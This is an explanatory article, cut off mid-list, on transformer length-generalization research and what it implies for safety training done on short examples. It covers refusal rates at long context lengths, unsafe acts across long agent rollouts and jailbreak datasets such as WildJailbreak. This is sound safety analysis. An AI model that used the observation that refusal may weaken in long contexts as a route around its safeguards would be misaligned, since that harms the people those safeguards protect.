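# What Transformer Length Generalization Research Predicts About Safety Training on Short Examples

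## What is length generalization, and why does it matter for safety training?

Length generalization is a trained model's ability to behave correctly on inputs longer than any in its training data. Researchers study it mostly in transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and mostly on small tasks with exact answers, such as adding numbers. It matters for safety because developers teach language models to refuse harmful requests and stay within stated limits largely with short examples of one question and one answer, but people then give the same models whole books, large code bases and jobs that last for hours.

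### How a language model reads and learns

A language model splits text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and continues the text one token at a time. At each step, it uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then adds one of them to the sequence. The context length is the number of tokens the model is processing at a given step, and the context window is the maximum it can process. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages.

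Transformers pass information between tokens through attention. At each position, the network gives every token up to that point a relevance score, then converts the scores into weights that add up to one. A token with score *s* gets the weight e^*s* divided by the sum of these exponentials over all the tokens in view. If a thousand tokens have equal scores, each gets a weight of one thousandth, and adding another thousand with the same score halves that weight. Attention alone ignores word order, so a transformer also needs a positional encoding, which represents each token's position or the distance between two tokens.

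Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. In fine-tuning, they adjust the parameters further on a much smaller set of examples. Most safety training happens in this stage, and many of the examples teach the model to refuse requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions. The leading methods differ in who or what rates the model's answers, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) point out in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that they all rely on comparing outputs, usually two texts, for a single short text input.

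### A rule that should not depend on length

A child who can add 16-digit numbers by carrying can also add 100-digit numbers, because the procedure is the same. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) holds language models to the same standard, but their accuracy on addition collapses when the numbers are longer than those in training. The training length is the length of the longest examples from which the model learned the skill, here 16 digits. Up to that length, a model can get every sum right without carrying, by using another pattern that happens to give the same answers, so tests on numbers of 16 digits or fewer can't show whether it learned to carry.

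Training on longer examples is the obvious remedy, but Chen, Ma and Li (2025) name two obstacles in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*. Longer sequences need more compute and memory, and they are rare. For example, *TrajLong* (2026), a project on training models for long tasks, had about 30 billion tokens of background text, but about 76% of the records were shorter than 2,000 tokens.

### The 2022 experiments

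*Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested models on two tasks. In parity, the model reads a string of ones and zeros and answers whether the number of ones is odd or even. In variable assignment, it reads a small Python program that sets true-or-false variables line by line and gives the value of the last variable. Both tasks have a simple solution at any length: read from left to right and keep a running record.

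The researchers fine-tuned Google's LaMDA language model in four sizes, from 244 million to 64 billion parameters. Parity strings had 10 to 21 bits in training and 3 to 40 in the test. The programs had lengths of 3 to 8 in training and up to 19 in the test. Accuracy was perfect or nearly perfect inside the training range and fell quickly outside it. The largest model failed in the same way as the smallest.

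In a variation on the parity task, Anil and colleagues fixed every string at 30 bits and varied only the number of ones, training on strings with 10 to 20 ones and testing on strings with 1 to 30. Accuracy was 100% inside the training range and no better than guessing outside it, even though all the inputs were the same length. Their explanation is that the network counts all the ones at once and maps the count to an answer, a shortcut that fails for a count of 25 because the network learned the mapping only for counts of 10 to 20.

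Models with the same architecture, the same data and about the same error at training lengths differed widely on longer strings when the researchers changed only settings such as the learning rate. This matters a good deal for safety testing because good results on short inputs did not show which model would perform well on long ones.

Written-out reasoning helped only in some conditions. When Anil and colleagues fine-tuned models to write intermediate steps, a "scratchpad", before the answer, accuracy still fell beyond the training length, and on overlong inputs the models made mistakes even in the early steps. But without any fine-tuning, a 128-billion-parameter LaMDA scored well above chance on 20-flip coin puzzles when its prompt included a few shorter puzzles with step-by-step solutions. Fine-tuning the model with worked examples in the prompt improved the coin-flip results further.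 On variable assignment, where the model was already weak, a model fine-tuned this way did about as badly on longer programs as one fine-tuned without worked examples.

Researchers have since extended these limits. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, list new positional encodings, changed input formats, modified attention and looped networks as methods. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2024), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, found algorithmic tasks on which ordinary transformers generalize well to longer inputs without such changes. Some of the largest gains come from combining written steps with tools. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), Mamba models, which are not transformers, learned to multiply numbers of up to 10 digits and kept high accuracy on numbers of up to 1,000 digits. In the paper's addition experiments,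 models trained without the steps or without the tools generalized little or not at all to longer numbers.

The original failure is still easy to reproduce. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026), models trained only on final answers scored between 0.00 and 0.04 (0 is chance) on sequences twice as long as those in training.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took the model 30 hours. This is compatible with the previous result, since current models write out their steps, use tools and, increasingly, train on long material. For example, a quarter of the *TrajLong* training mixture, 10 billion tokens, consists of recorded runs of agents, which are language models that repeatedly call tools such as a search engine and read the results.

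### How short the safety examples are

Public safety data have only partly followed. *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset that many safety studies use, pairs single questions with single answers. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) gives token counts for two other common datasets: HarmBench, which contains plain harmful requests, and WildJailbreak, which wraps such requests in longer disguises. *LongSafety* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a training set built to fill the gap at long lengths. Lu and colleagues' *LongSafety* (2025) is a separate benchmark with the same name.

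For the other side of the comparison, *Interlock* (2026) and *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) report the length of agent rollouts. A rollout is one complete run of a model on a task, including all its steps and tool results. The last row of the table comes from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5* page.

| Text | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench requests | mean 18 tokens, longest 39 | *Test-Time Safety Alignment* |
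| WildJailbreak harmful prompts | mean 142 tokens, longest 614 | *Test-Time Safety Alignment* |
| LongSafety benchmark cases | mean 5,424 words | Lu and colleagues |
| LongSafety training set | mean 40,900 tokens | Huang and colleagues |
| Agent rollouts in training | mean 32,212 tokens | *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* |
| Agent rollouts, search tasks | mean 65,910 tokens | *TrajLong* |
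| Agent rollouts, coding tasks | mean 82,590 tokens | *TrajLong* |
| Completed agent rollouts | median 74,385 tokens, 95th percentile 171,549 | *Interlock* |
| Context window, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,000,000 tokens | Anthropic |

The median *Interlock* rollout is about 500 times as long as the average WildJailbreak prompt and about 4,000 times as long as the average HarmBench request. Counting the answers in the safety sets would shrink these multiples somewhat. The multiples also describe only public data, and the leading developers publish little about the length of their own safety examples, some of which may be much longer.

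There are exceptions in published work. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a judge compares whole multi-step rollouts, so training can favor an early refusal over a late abort. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young nonetheless think that training on multi-step tasks and tool use is typically meant to make models more capable, while alignment training relies on short examples. Testing has also been moving toward longer tasks. Anthropic's alignment testing now includes them, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), "though it still has limits".

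### Input, steps and output

"Long" here can mean that a model reads a long input, takes many turns or steps, or writes a long output. These often grow together, but not in proportion. Rollouts in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* averaged 52 turns in about 32,000 tokens, while the median *Interlock* rollout had 25 turns in more than twice as many tokens. In the parity experiment with 30-bit strings, the number of changes to track grew while the input stayed the same size.

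A longer rollout is more likely to include an unsafe act, even if the agent's behavior at each step stays the same. Suppose an agent acts safely at each tool call with probability 0.99, independently of the others. Over 40 calls, the median in *Interlock*, the chance of a rollout with no unsafe act is 0.99^40, or about 67%. Over 70 calls, the 95th percentile, it is about 49%. A drop in safety per rollout is therefore weak evidence that length has changed the agent's behavior, unless someone has also measured the rate per step.

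Output is usually the smallest of the three. In the tests reported on Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page, the model processed 28.3 billion input tokens and generated 275 million output tokens, just under 1% as many. Part of that gap probably comes from counting the same tokens repeatedly, because an agent usually passes its whole history back to the model at each step. Outputs can still be long, and TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* listing gives a limit of 128,000 tokens for a single answer.

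Safety training may act on only the first few words of such an answer. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares a model's predictions for each token of its reply with those of a copy that was also given a safety prompt, over 500 harmful examples. The predictions differed most in the first 10 tokens, and the difference faded after about the 30th. This fits the idea that whether the model refuses is determined at the start of its reply. The result concerns output, though, and a model that refuses at the start of a short reply could still fail to refuse after 100,000 tokens of input.

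### Safety as a rate

Addition has one right answer, and *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* argues that a model with 95% accuracy has not learned to add. Safety dispositions such as refusal need a different standard because they are propensities that come from training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young define a propensity as what a model tends to do and a capability as what it would usually manage if it tried. A model may be able to explain how to build a bioweapon but tend not to. A safety disposition should therefore be measured as a rate over many cases.

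Let *p*(*L*) be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses at context length *L*. Refusal generalizes in length if *p*(*L*) stays close to its short-context value as *L* passes the training length. A drop from 98% to 96% would be a mild loss and a drop from 98% to 60% a serious one, whereas for addition both would count as errors. The refusal rate on harmless requests must also stay stable, because a model that refused everything past 50,000 tokens would have a perfect *p*(*L*) at those lengths but would be useless.

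Short safety training means fine-tuning a model for safe behavior on examples far shorter than the contexts it handles in use. If a model has learned a behavior only this way, the parity results give reason to worry about *p*(*L*) at 100,000 tokens, especially because equal scores at short lengths hid large differences at longer ones. But parity depends on every bit of the input, while the harm in a request often lies in one sentence, which may be just as recognizable after a hundred pages as on its own. The prediction for safety training therefore depends largely on which kinds of rule still work on longer inputs.

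## Which rules learned on short inputs hold on longer ones?

Transformers apply some rules correctly to inputs much longer than those they were trained on, but fail on other rules that look no harder to a person. The best predictor so far is whether a short program, using only operations that are easy for a transformer, can compute the rule at every length. This began as a 2023 conjecture based on small experiments. Researchers have since proved versions of it for idealized training and begun to estimate how long training inputs must be for a rule to hold on longer ones.

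### Programs for a transformer

Apart from positional encodings, a transformer applies the same weights to 20 tokens or 2,000, so it follows one procedure for inputs of any length. Zhou and colleagues therefore asked which procedures are simple for a transformer, because they thought training tends to find those. They measured simplicity with RASP, a small programming language modeled on the transformer. A RASP program can change each token separately and gather information from earlier tokens, as attention does. It has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Their restricted version, RASP-L (for "learnable"), also forbids most arithmetic on positions. For example, a program can check which of two tokens comes first but can't compute which token is halfway through the input.

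The RASP-L conjecture is that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy on a task will probably generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only at the training lengths. Variety mattered in a counting task, where the model receives two numbers and writes out every number from the first to the second. Models trained on sequences of 1 to 50 numbers counted almost perfectly on sequences of up to 100, while models trained on sequences of only one length did not generalize at all.

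Copying, where the model reads a string and then writes it out again, shows the divide most clearly. Models trained on strings of up to 40 tokens copied 50-token strings perfectly when no token appeared twice, but models failed beyond their training length when the strings contained only two kinds of token, and therefore many repeats.

Suppose a model is copying the string *a c d b* and has written *a c*. It can find the earlier *c*, see that *d* followed it, and write *d*. Attention can do this with a pattern called an induction head, which works at any length because it matches tokens regardless of the distance between them. Now suppose the string is *a b a a b* and the model has written *a b a*. The original has three *a*'s, followed by *b*, *a* and *b*, so matching the last token doesn't determine the next one. Matching the last two tokens would be enough here, but longer strings of two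 symbols also repeat longer sequences. The general solution is to work out that three tokens have been copied and go to the fourth, which requires arithmetic on positions. Zhou and colleagues expect position vectors that support this arithmetic at 20 tokens to stop working at 50, since no natural representation works for both lengths.

The conjecture also explains why writing out intermediate steps helps on some tasks and hurts on others. A transformer cannot track parity through a long string in one pass, but if it writes the running parity after each 1, every new token needs only a small update. With this format and markers that label each position, most models trained on strings of more than about 35 bits got 50-bit strings right. When the task was to find the most frequent symbol, writing out steps lowered accuracy because the steps were harder to compute than the answer.

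### What "eventually generalizes" means

Zhou and colleagues had no proof, and RASP-L had no complete formal definition, so nobody could show that a task lacked a program. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) supplied much of what was missing in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. (This is a different Huang from the one behind the LongSafety training set.) They used C-RASP, a language whose programs can, at each position, test the current token, count how many positions so far pass a test, and add, subtract or compare the counts. In their extended version, programs can also look a fixed distance back and use repeating position patterns, such as odd and even.

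One of their sample programs decides whether an *a* directly followed by a *b* occurs anywhere in a string:

1. At each position, check whether the previous token is *a*.
2. Mark the position if it is and the current token is *b*.
3. Count the marks so far.
4. At the end of the string, accept if the count is at least one.

This works on ten tokens or ten million. Another rule applies to strings of *a*, *b* and a filler symbol *e*, and accepts a string if its last symbol other than *e* is *b*. A person would find this rule about as easy, but Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program can implement it. Roughly, counting the *a*'s and *b*'s doesn't reveal their order, and the program can look back only a fixed distance, so it can't find the last *a* or *b* if too much filler follows it.

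The limit transformer, a mathematical idealization that nobody trains, connects the programs to neural networks. It accepts inputs of any length but has fixed width and precision. It can use position only through encodings that repeat after a set number of tokens and through a distance term that acts only between nearby tokens. Every program in the extended C-RASP corresponds to a limit transformer of this kind.

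Their main theorem concerns an idealized form of training. For each context window *n*, a learner considers the transformers that are correct on every input of up to *n*/2 tokens and picks one that is nearly the simplest, with few layers, small weights, low precision and little attention between distant positions. If a limit transformer can express the rule, then for every *n* above some threshold *N*₀, the chosen transformer is also correct on inputs of up to *n* tokens. This is because the preference for simplicity leaves finitely many candidate algorithms, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some finite length. Once the training inputs are long enough to expose all of those mistakes, only correct algorithms remain.

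So "eventually" means that a threshold exists, but the theorem gives no value for it, and it could be 30 tokens or 30 million. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can use the size of a C-RASP program to compute a training length that is always sufficient, even for programs that correspond to two layers. A developer therefore can't use the theorem to tell whether 614 tokens, the length of the longest WildJailbreak prompt, is enough for a rule about refusing. The idealized learner also sees every possible input up to length *n*/2, and there are more than a billion 30-bit strings alone.

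If no limit transformer can express a rule, the theorem does not rule out success at twice the training length, so the evidence about such rules is mainly experimental. Huang and colleagues proved that copying arbitrary strings is one of these rules. In a limit transformer, all the information that computation on the second half of an input uses from the first half fits into a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. A string of 1,000 tokens of two kinds carries 1,000 bits, while the base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is about 10. Whatever the constant of proportionality, long enough strings exceed this limit and cannot be copied.

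The experimental results matched the theory. Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, the models generalized where a program existed and failed where none did or where the researchers found none. On 17 simple formal languages, the models generalized on the 13 for which the researchers found programs and failed on the four they proved had none. The researchers chose their training settings based on accuracy on inputs of up to 100 tokens, so the models had some indirect help with generalizing.

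### How a short string can stand in for a long one

Izzo and colleagues estimated the threshold for transformers with one or two layers. Let *f* be the true rule, *g* a trained model that agrees with it on all short inputs, and *x* a long input. Suppose there is a short string *z* such that *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) and *g*(*z*) = *g*(*x*). Then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*z*) = *g*(*z*) = *g*(*x*), so the model is right on *x*. Izzo and colleagues call this simulating the long string with a short one.

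In a one-layer model, such strings usually exist because attention takes an average, which depends on the proportions of the tokens rather than their number. Suppose *x* has 60,000 A's, 30,000 B's and 10,000 C's, and ends in B. The true rule reads only A and B and returns the share of A, 60,000/90,000, or two thirds. The trained model may have learned something else that reads all three. The 10-token string *z*, with six A's, three B's and one C, also ends in B and has the same proportions as *x*. The rule therefore gives the same answer on both strings, and so does the model. If the model was right on every string of up to 10 tokens, it is also right on *x*.

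A short string usually can't match a longer string's proportions exactly. In a string with 61,234 A's, 28,766 B's and 10,000 C's, the correct share of A's among the A's and B's is 0.6804. The best 10-token imitation gives 0.667, a 100-token string with 61, 29 and 10 gives 0.678, and a 1,000-token string with 612, 288 and 100 gives 0.680. More precise answers therefore require longer training strings.

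Rules about rare tokens require an even longer short string. Suppose the rule compares two rare tokens, the trained model also reads the common ones, and the tolerated error is 1%. The short string may need about 100 rare tokens to get their ratio right to within 1%, and then about 10,000 common ones to keep the rare tokens to about 1% of what the model reads. In general, for an error *ε*, the string's length grows with 1/*ε*².

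Theorem 4.1 in the paper makes this exact. Let *f* and *g* be one-layer limit transformers. If they differ by at most *ε* on all inputs of up to *N* tokens, they differ by at most a constant times *ε* on inputs of every length, for some *N* no larger than a constant times

max{ 2^(*p*/*γ*), *L*² *Δ*⁷ |*Σ*|⁶ *τ*² / *ε*² }.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *ε* | the largest difference between the outputs of *f* and *g* on the short inputs |
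| *p* | the precision in bits: the computation rounds anything of size 2^−*p* or less to zero |
| *γ* | the smallest gap between two unequal attention scores in either model |
| *L* | how large the weights of the two models are, and so how far a small change in proportions can move the output (not a length) |
| *Δ* | the number of positions after which the positional encoding repeats |
| *Σ* | the vocabulary, or set of possible tokens; the formula uses its size |
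| *τ* | how many tokens back the distance between tokens can still affect attention directly |

The second term describes how demanding the rule is. It grows by a factor of 128 when the period *Δ* doubles, 64 when the vocabulary size doubles, and 4 when the tolerated error halves. It is an upper limit, not an estimate of what real models need. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the factor |*Σ*|⁶ alone is 10³⁰.

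The first term comes from an assumption that Huang and colleagues also make, that the model multiplies every attention score by the logarithm of the input length *N*. A score *s* then produces a weight proportional to *N*^*s* instead of the e^*s* of standard attention. In standard attention, a relevant token that scores 5 points above all the others gets about 13% of the weight among 1,000 tokens and 0.15% among 100,000. With the logarithmic factor, a lead of only 1.5 points gives it 97% of the weight among 1,000 tokens and 99.7% among 100,000.

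Without a correction of this kind, the influence of any fixed set of tokens shrinks toward zero as the input grows, so an idealized transformer could not contain an induction head. But assuming this correction means the theory leaves out dilution, the loss of attention to relevant text as other text accumulates, which is one of the main things that could go wrong in a long context.

The factor also makes attention all-or-nothing at large lengths. At 2^(*p*/*γ*) tokens or more, every score below the maximum rounds to zero, and the model takes a plain average over the top-scoring tokens. With 16 bits of precision (*p* = 16), the threshold is 65,536 tokens if the gap *γ* is 1, 256 if it is 2, and about 4.3 billion if it is one half. Izzo and colleagues note that attention can become this sharp at much shorter lengths, and in one of their trained models it was already close to a plain average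 over the relevant positions.

Their experiments support the result qualitatively. One-layer transformers learned a function of the difference between the numbers of zeros and ones in a string, divided by their sum. As the test strings grew, the error rose and then leveled off. The plateau was lower when the training strings were longer, and higher when the function was more sensitive to small changes in the proportions. Two-layer models behaved the same way on a task that generalizes the induction head. Izzo and colleagues also proved a bound for two layers, which grows exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) covers deeper networks of fixed precision.

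### Simpler rules need shorter examples

Chen and colleagues studied how simplicity relates to training length without assuming a particular network. Their learner lists all candidate rules from simplest to most complex and returns the first that fits every training example. In the worst case at each level of complexity, no learner can succeed with shorter training inputs. A finite automaton reads one symbol at a time and remembers only which of *c* states it is in. For rules that such a machine can compute, examples of up to 2*c* − 2 symbols suffice. For one-layer C-RASP programs, the required length grows at most with the square of *T*, a limit on the size of the numbers in the program. For context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as those in programming languages, there is no computable limit on the required length.

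Simplicity depends on the learner, however. Parity needs an automaton with only two states, one for even and one for odd, so a learner biased toward small automata could learn it from strings of at most two bits. Transformers fail at it, and no C-RASP program computes it. A rule that can be explained to a person in one short sentence may still be complex for a transformer.

Program size also resolved an apparent counterexample to the C-RASP account. Capping the number of ones in a parity string at, say, 100 makes a C-RASP program possible, so the theory predicted success, but transformers still failed on longer strings. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, point out that this program has to list every allowed count (0, 2, 4 and so on up to 100), whereas checking whether a string has more than 100 ones takes a single comparison.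 They proved that the number of training examples needed for the comparison grows only polynomially with the cap, while their upper bound for capped parity grows exponentially. In their experiments, transformers generalized almost perfectly on the comparison but failed on capped parity at moderate caps. This suggests a more useful version of the conjecture, in which a program's length matters more than its existence.

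### What the theory leaves out

The learners in these proofs fit their training data perfectly and then choose the simplest solution. Real training adjusts weights step by step on a sample of the data and may settle on something else. Yang and colleagues note that generalization in experiments is always partial. Transformers generalize from 50 tokens to 150, or from 40 to 500, but their accuracy drops at some greater length, even when they are large enough to represent the correct rule. Some trained transformers do seem to learn simple programs. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes a method that recovered short programs from small transformers that generalized to longer inputs, but not from those that didn't.

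Most of the experiments also start from an untrained network, whereas safety training starts from a pretrained model. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, tested whether the theory still holds after pretraining. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters on copying and lookup tasks with inputs of up to 100 tokens, then tested it on inputs of 101 to 200 tokens. In the training runs where the model had fully learned the short examples, accuracy on the longer ones stayed perfect on all six tasks that have a C-RASP program and fell on all four that do not. Those four were copying strings with repeated tokens, forward and backward, and finding the token just before or just after the last occurrence of a given token.

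Tests on larger models showed that pretraining does affect performance on short inputs. Without fine-tuning, Llama and Qwen models with up to 70 billion parameters copied 50-token strings with repeats almost perfectly, although the theory counts this task as hard. They did poorly at finding the neighbor of a token's first occurrence, which the theory counts as easy. But when the models copied scrambled Latin paragraphs of about 500 tokens, their errors began almost only at tokens that had different successors elsewhere in the text, where an induction head can't tell which successor to copy. The fine-tuning evidence comes from one fairly small model, and Veitsman and colleagues leave open whether these limits matter for models whose pretraining already includes very long inputs.

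The guarantees are also limited to transformers with no positional encoding or with absolute encodings, which give each position its own vector, as *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) notes. Many current models instead use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each token's vector by an angle proportional to its position. Veitsman and colleagues found in experiments, without a proof, that the predictions also fit models with RoPE.

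Natural language is the theory's largest omission. The theory deals with strings of symbols and rules that have exact answers, and nobody has written a program that recognizes a harmful request. Even for simple rules, short and long inputs must resemble each other. When Izzo and colleagues bounded the average error instead of the worst case, they had to assume that the same random process produces the tokens at both lengths. In their example of why some such assumption is necessary, short inputs use one set of tokens and long inputs use another, so good performance on the short ones implies nothing about the long ones, whatever the training length. A model that learned to refuse from single questions, and is then used mostly to read code and tool results, is closer to that example than to the strings of A's and B's.

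## Why do trained transformers fail beyond their training length?

The theory of short programs predicts which rules a transformer could apply at any length, but it doesn't explain why a model that predicts text well with 1,000 tokens of context can produce nonsense with 1,400. Experiments since 2021 point to two causes. Past the training length, the positional encoding produces values that never came up in training. Prolonged training at one length also gradually makes a model worse at longer ones.

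### Absolute encodings

A transformer computes a list of numbers called the query, *q*, for the token at position *t*, and another called the key, *k*, for the token at each position *i* up to and including *t*. The attention score is their dot product, *q* · *k*, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A positional encoding has to change either the lists or the score.

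The original 2017 transformer used absolute encodings, which add a position vector to each token's vector before the first layer. In the learned version, which GPT-3 used, the model learns a separate vector for each position. A model trained on sequences of up to 2,048 tokens has no vector for position 2,049, so it can't process a longer input.

The sinusoidal version computes the vector for position *j* from a formula, so every position has one. It consists of pairs sin(*ωj*) and cos(*ωj*), with frequencies *ω* that fall from nearly 1 to 1/10,000. The fastest waves repeat about every six tokens and the slowest about every 63,000. During training on 512 tokens, the slowest sine only takes values between 0 and 0.05, but at position 5,000 it is 0.48.

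Such a value affects most of the score. If *e* is a token's own vector and *p* its position vector, the first layer computes the query from *e* + *p* at position *t* and the key from *e* + *p* at position *i*. Their product has four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. All but the first include a position vector.

In *Train Short, Test Long*, Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) measured how far past its training length a transformer can go before its predictions get worse. They trained a 16-layer model with sinusoidal position vectors on 512-token sequences of Wikipedia text, then measured its perplexity on longer sequences. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better, and extra context should reduce it. The model's perplexity improved for 20 tokens past the training length,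 stayed level until 50, and then got worse. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters and far more training text, perplexity got worse from the first extra token.

### RoPE

RoPE is now a core component of transformers for language, images and 3D data, according to Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*. It adds nothing to the token vectors. Instead, it splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. Rotation by an angle *a* multiplies the pair by the matrix

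R(*a*) = [ cos *a*, −sin *a* ; sin *a*, cos *a* ],

where the semicolon separates the two rows. With a rotation speed *θ*, the pair's contribution to the score is

(R(*tθ*) *q*) · (R(*iθ*) *k*) = *q* · R((*i* − *t*)*θ*) *k*.

The two absolute positions cancel, leaving only the distance between the tokens. If a paragraph moves from the start of a document to token 5,000, the attention scores between its tokens stay the same.

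Distances longer than the training length are still new to the model, though. Each pair rotates at its own speed, and *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that different dimensions therefore respond to distance on different scales. A pair with *θ* = 1 makes a full turn about every six tokens, so training on 1,024 tokens covers all its angles many times. If a pair has *θ* = 0.001, and its query and key point in the same direction and have length 1, it contributes cos(0.001 × distance) to the score. This contribution falls from 1 to 0.52 over the trained distances and reaches −1 at 3,142 tokens, where a perfect match lowers the token's score.

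In the Wikipedia experiments, RoPE did slightly better than sinusoidal vectors. Perplexity improved for up to 200 tokens past a training length of 512, and for up to 100 tokens past a training length of 1,024.

### ALiBi and the T5 bias

Press and colleagues proposed ALiBi (attention with linear biases), which drops position vectors and subtracts a penalty from the score:

score = *q* · *k* − *m*(*t* − *i*).

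The slope *m* differs between attention heads, which compute attention in parallel within a layer. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256, and they stay fixed during training. Past the training length, the penalty keeps growing with distance at the same rate, so a model can handle a distance of 3,000 tokens much as it handled 300.

The drawback is that distant text gets less attention. In the head with the gentlest slope, a token 1,000 positions back has 3.9 subtracted from its attention score, which cuts its weight relative to the current token to 2% of what it would otherwise be. A token 10,000 positions back has 39 subtracted and gets almost no weight unless it matches the query extremely strongly.

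On Wikipedia, an ALiBi model trained on 512-token sequences had a perplexity of 19.7 at that length and 18.4 at 3,072 tokens. The latter was better than the 18.7 of a sinusoidal model trained on 3,072-token sequences. On the larger corpus, perplexity was best at about twice the training length and stayed good up to 10,000 tokens.

The T5 bias, named after a Google model, also changes the score according to distance, but it looks up the change in a table learned in training. All distances over 128 tokens share one entry, so a model trained on 512 tokens already has a trained value for a distance of 5,000. In the Wikipedia experiments, perplexity with the T5 bias improved for up to 600 tokens past the training length of 512, but training took at least twice as long as with sinusoidal vectors.

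### A comparison on exact tasks

Good perplexity on long text can be misleading evidence of length generalization, because most words are predictable from the few sentences before them. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) therefore compared positional encodings on tasks with exact answers in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*. They trained transformers with about 107 million parameters from scratch, using sinusoidal vectors, RoPE, ALiBi, the T5 bias or no positional encoding, and repeated each combination of encoding and task with three random seeds. The ten tasks included copying, reversing, addition, sorting, parity and following chains of variable assignments. For most tasks, training inputs had lengths from 1 to 20 and test inputs from 1 to 40.

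Nearly all the models were perfect or nearly perfect at the training lengths. On longer inputs, the models without positional encoding had the best average rank across the tasks, just ahead of those with the T5 bias. ALiBi ranked in the middle. RoPE and sinusoidal vectors both did poorly, with RoPE only marginally better. Writing out intermediate steps helped only on addition, so the choice of encoding still mattered.

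A transformer without a positional encoding can still work out the order of tokens, because each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. Suppose an attention head weights all of these tokens equally, and only the first token of the text carries a 1 while the others carry 0. At position *t*, the head outputs the average, 1/*t*, from which the next part of the network can recover *t*. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that later layers can then compute distances between tokens. They also compared attention patterns and found that models without an encoding most resembled those with the T5 bias, attending to both nearby and distant tokens.

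They also trained three models with 1.3 billion parameters on computer code, with a training length of 1,024 tokens. The table gives the perplexity for the last tokens of files 4,000 to 4,250 tokens long, as the models received more of the preceding code.

| Context length (tokens) | No encoding | ALiBi | RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 (training length) | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 1,200 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
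| 1,400 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 159 |
| 1,600 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 723 |
| 1,800 | 27 | 14 | 1,115 |
| 2,048 | 110 | 38 | 989 |
| 2,560 | 414 | 129 | 960 |

RoPE has the lowest perplexity at the training length but is useless 400 tokens beyond it. The other two also fail, but at longer lengths. The ALiBi result conflicts with that of Press and colleagues, whose 1.3-billion-parameter model with the same training length performed best near 2,000 tokens. The results may differ because code depends more on exact references to distant lines than the web pages and books their model trained on, but neither experiment tests this explanation.

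Kazemnejad and colleagues also fine-tuned the three larger models on their short tasks, in what they call a preliminary exploration. The encodings all performed the same, because even the longest test inputs were much shorter than the 1,024-token pretraining length. This setup is closer to safety training, which also starts from a pretrained model.

### Training the model on positions it will need later

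If unfamiliar positions cause the failure, training on those positions should reduce it, even when the training inputs stay short. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) tested this by giving short sequences large position numbers. Five tokens might get positions 3, 41, 97, 210 and 388, in order but with random gaps. On a task of finding a missing duplicate, a model trained this way on sequences of up to 40 tokens reached strong accuracy on lengths of 41 to 500. It reached that accuracy significantly faster than a model with an ordinary encoding trained on sequences of up to 500 tokens, because short sequences take much less compute to process.

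*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) describes a simpler version, which adds a random number between 0 and 400 to all the positions in each training batch. The paper concludes that unseen positions are a main obstacle to length generalization. Removing the positional encoding altogether also helped on parity and bracket matching.

### The same training, different results

In the parity experiments of Anil and colleagues, results on longer strings depended on settings such as the learning rate. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, found that the random seed alone is enough. (This is a different Zhou from the one behind the RASP-L conjecture.)

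They trained small transformers, with 25 million parameters, to add numbers of up to 40 digits and tested them on up to 100. Their recipe had four parts:

- an encoding called FIRE, from *Functional Interpolation for Relative Positions Improves Long Context Transformers* (2023), which divides the logarithm of the distance by the logarithm of the current length, so that the learned part of the encoding always receives a number between 0 and 1;
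- randomized positions;
- digits in reverse order, so that the model starts with the ones, as a person does;
- a letter in front of each digit to mark its place, so that 42 + 39 becomes a4b2 + a3b9.

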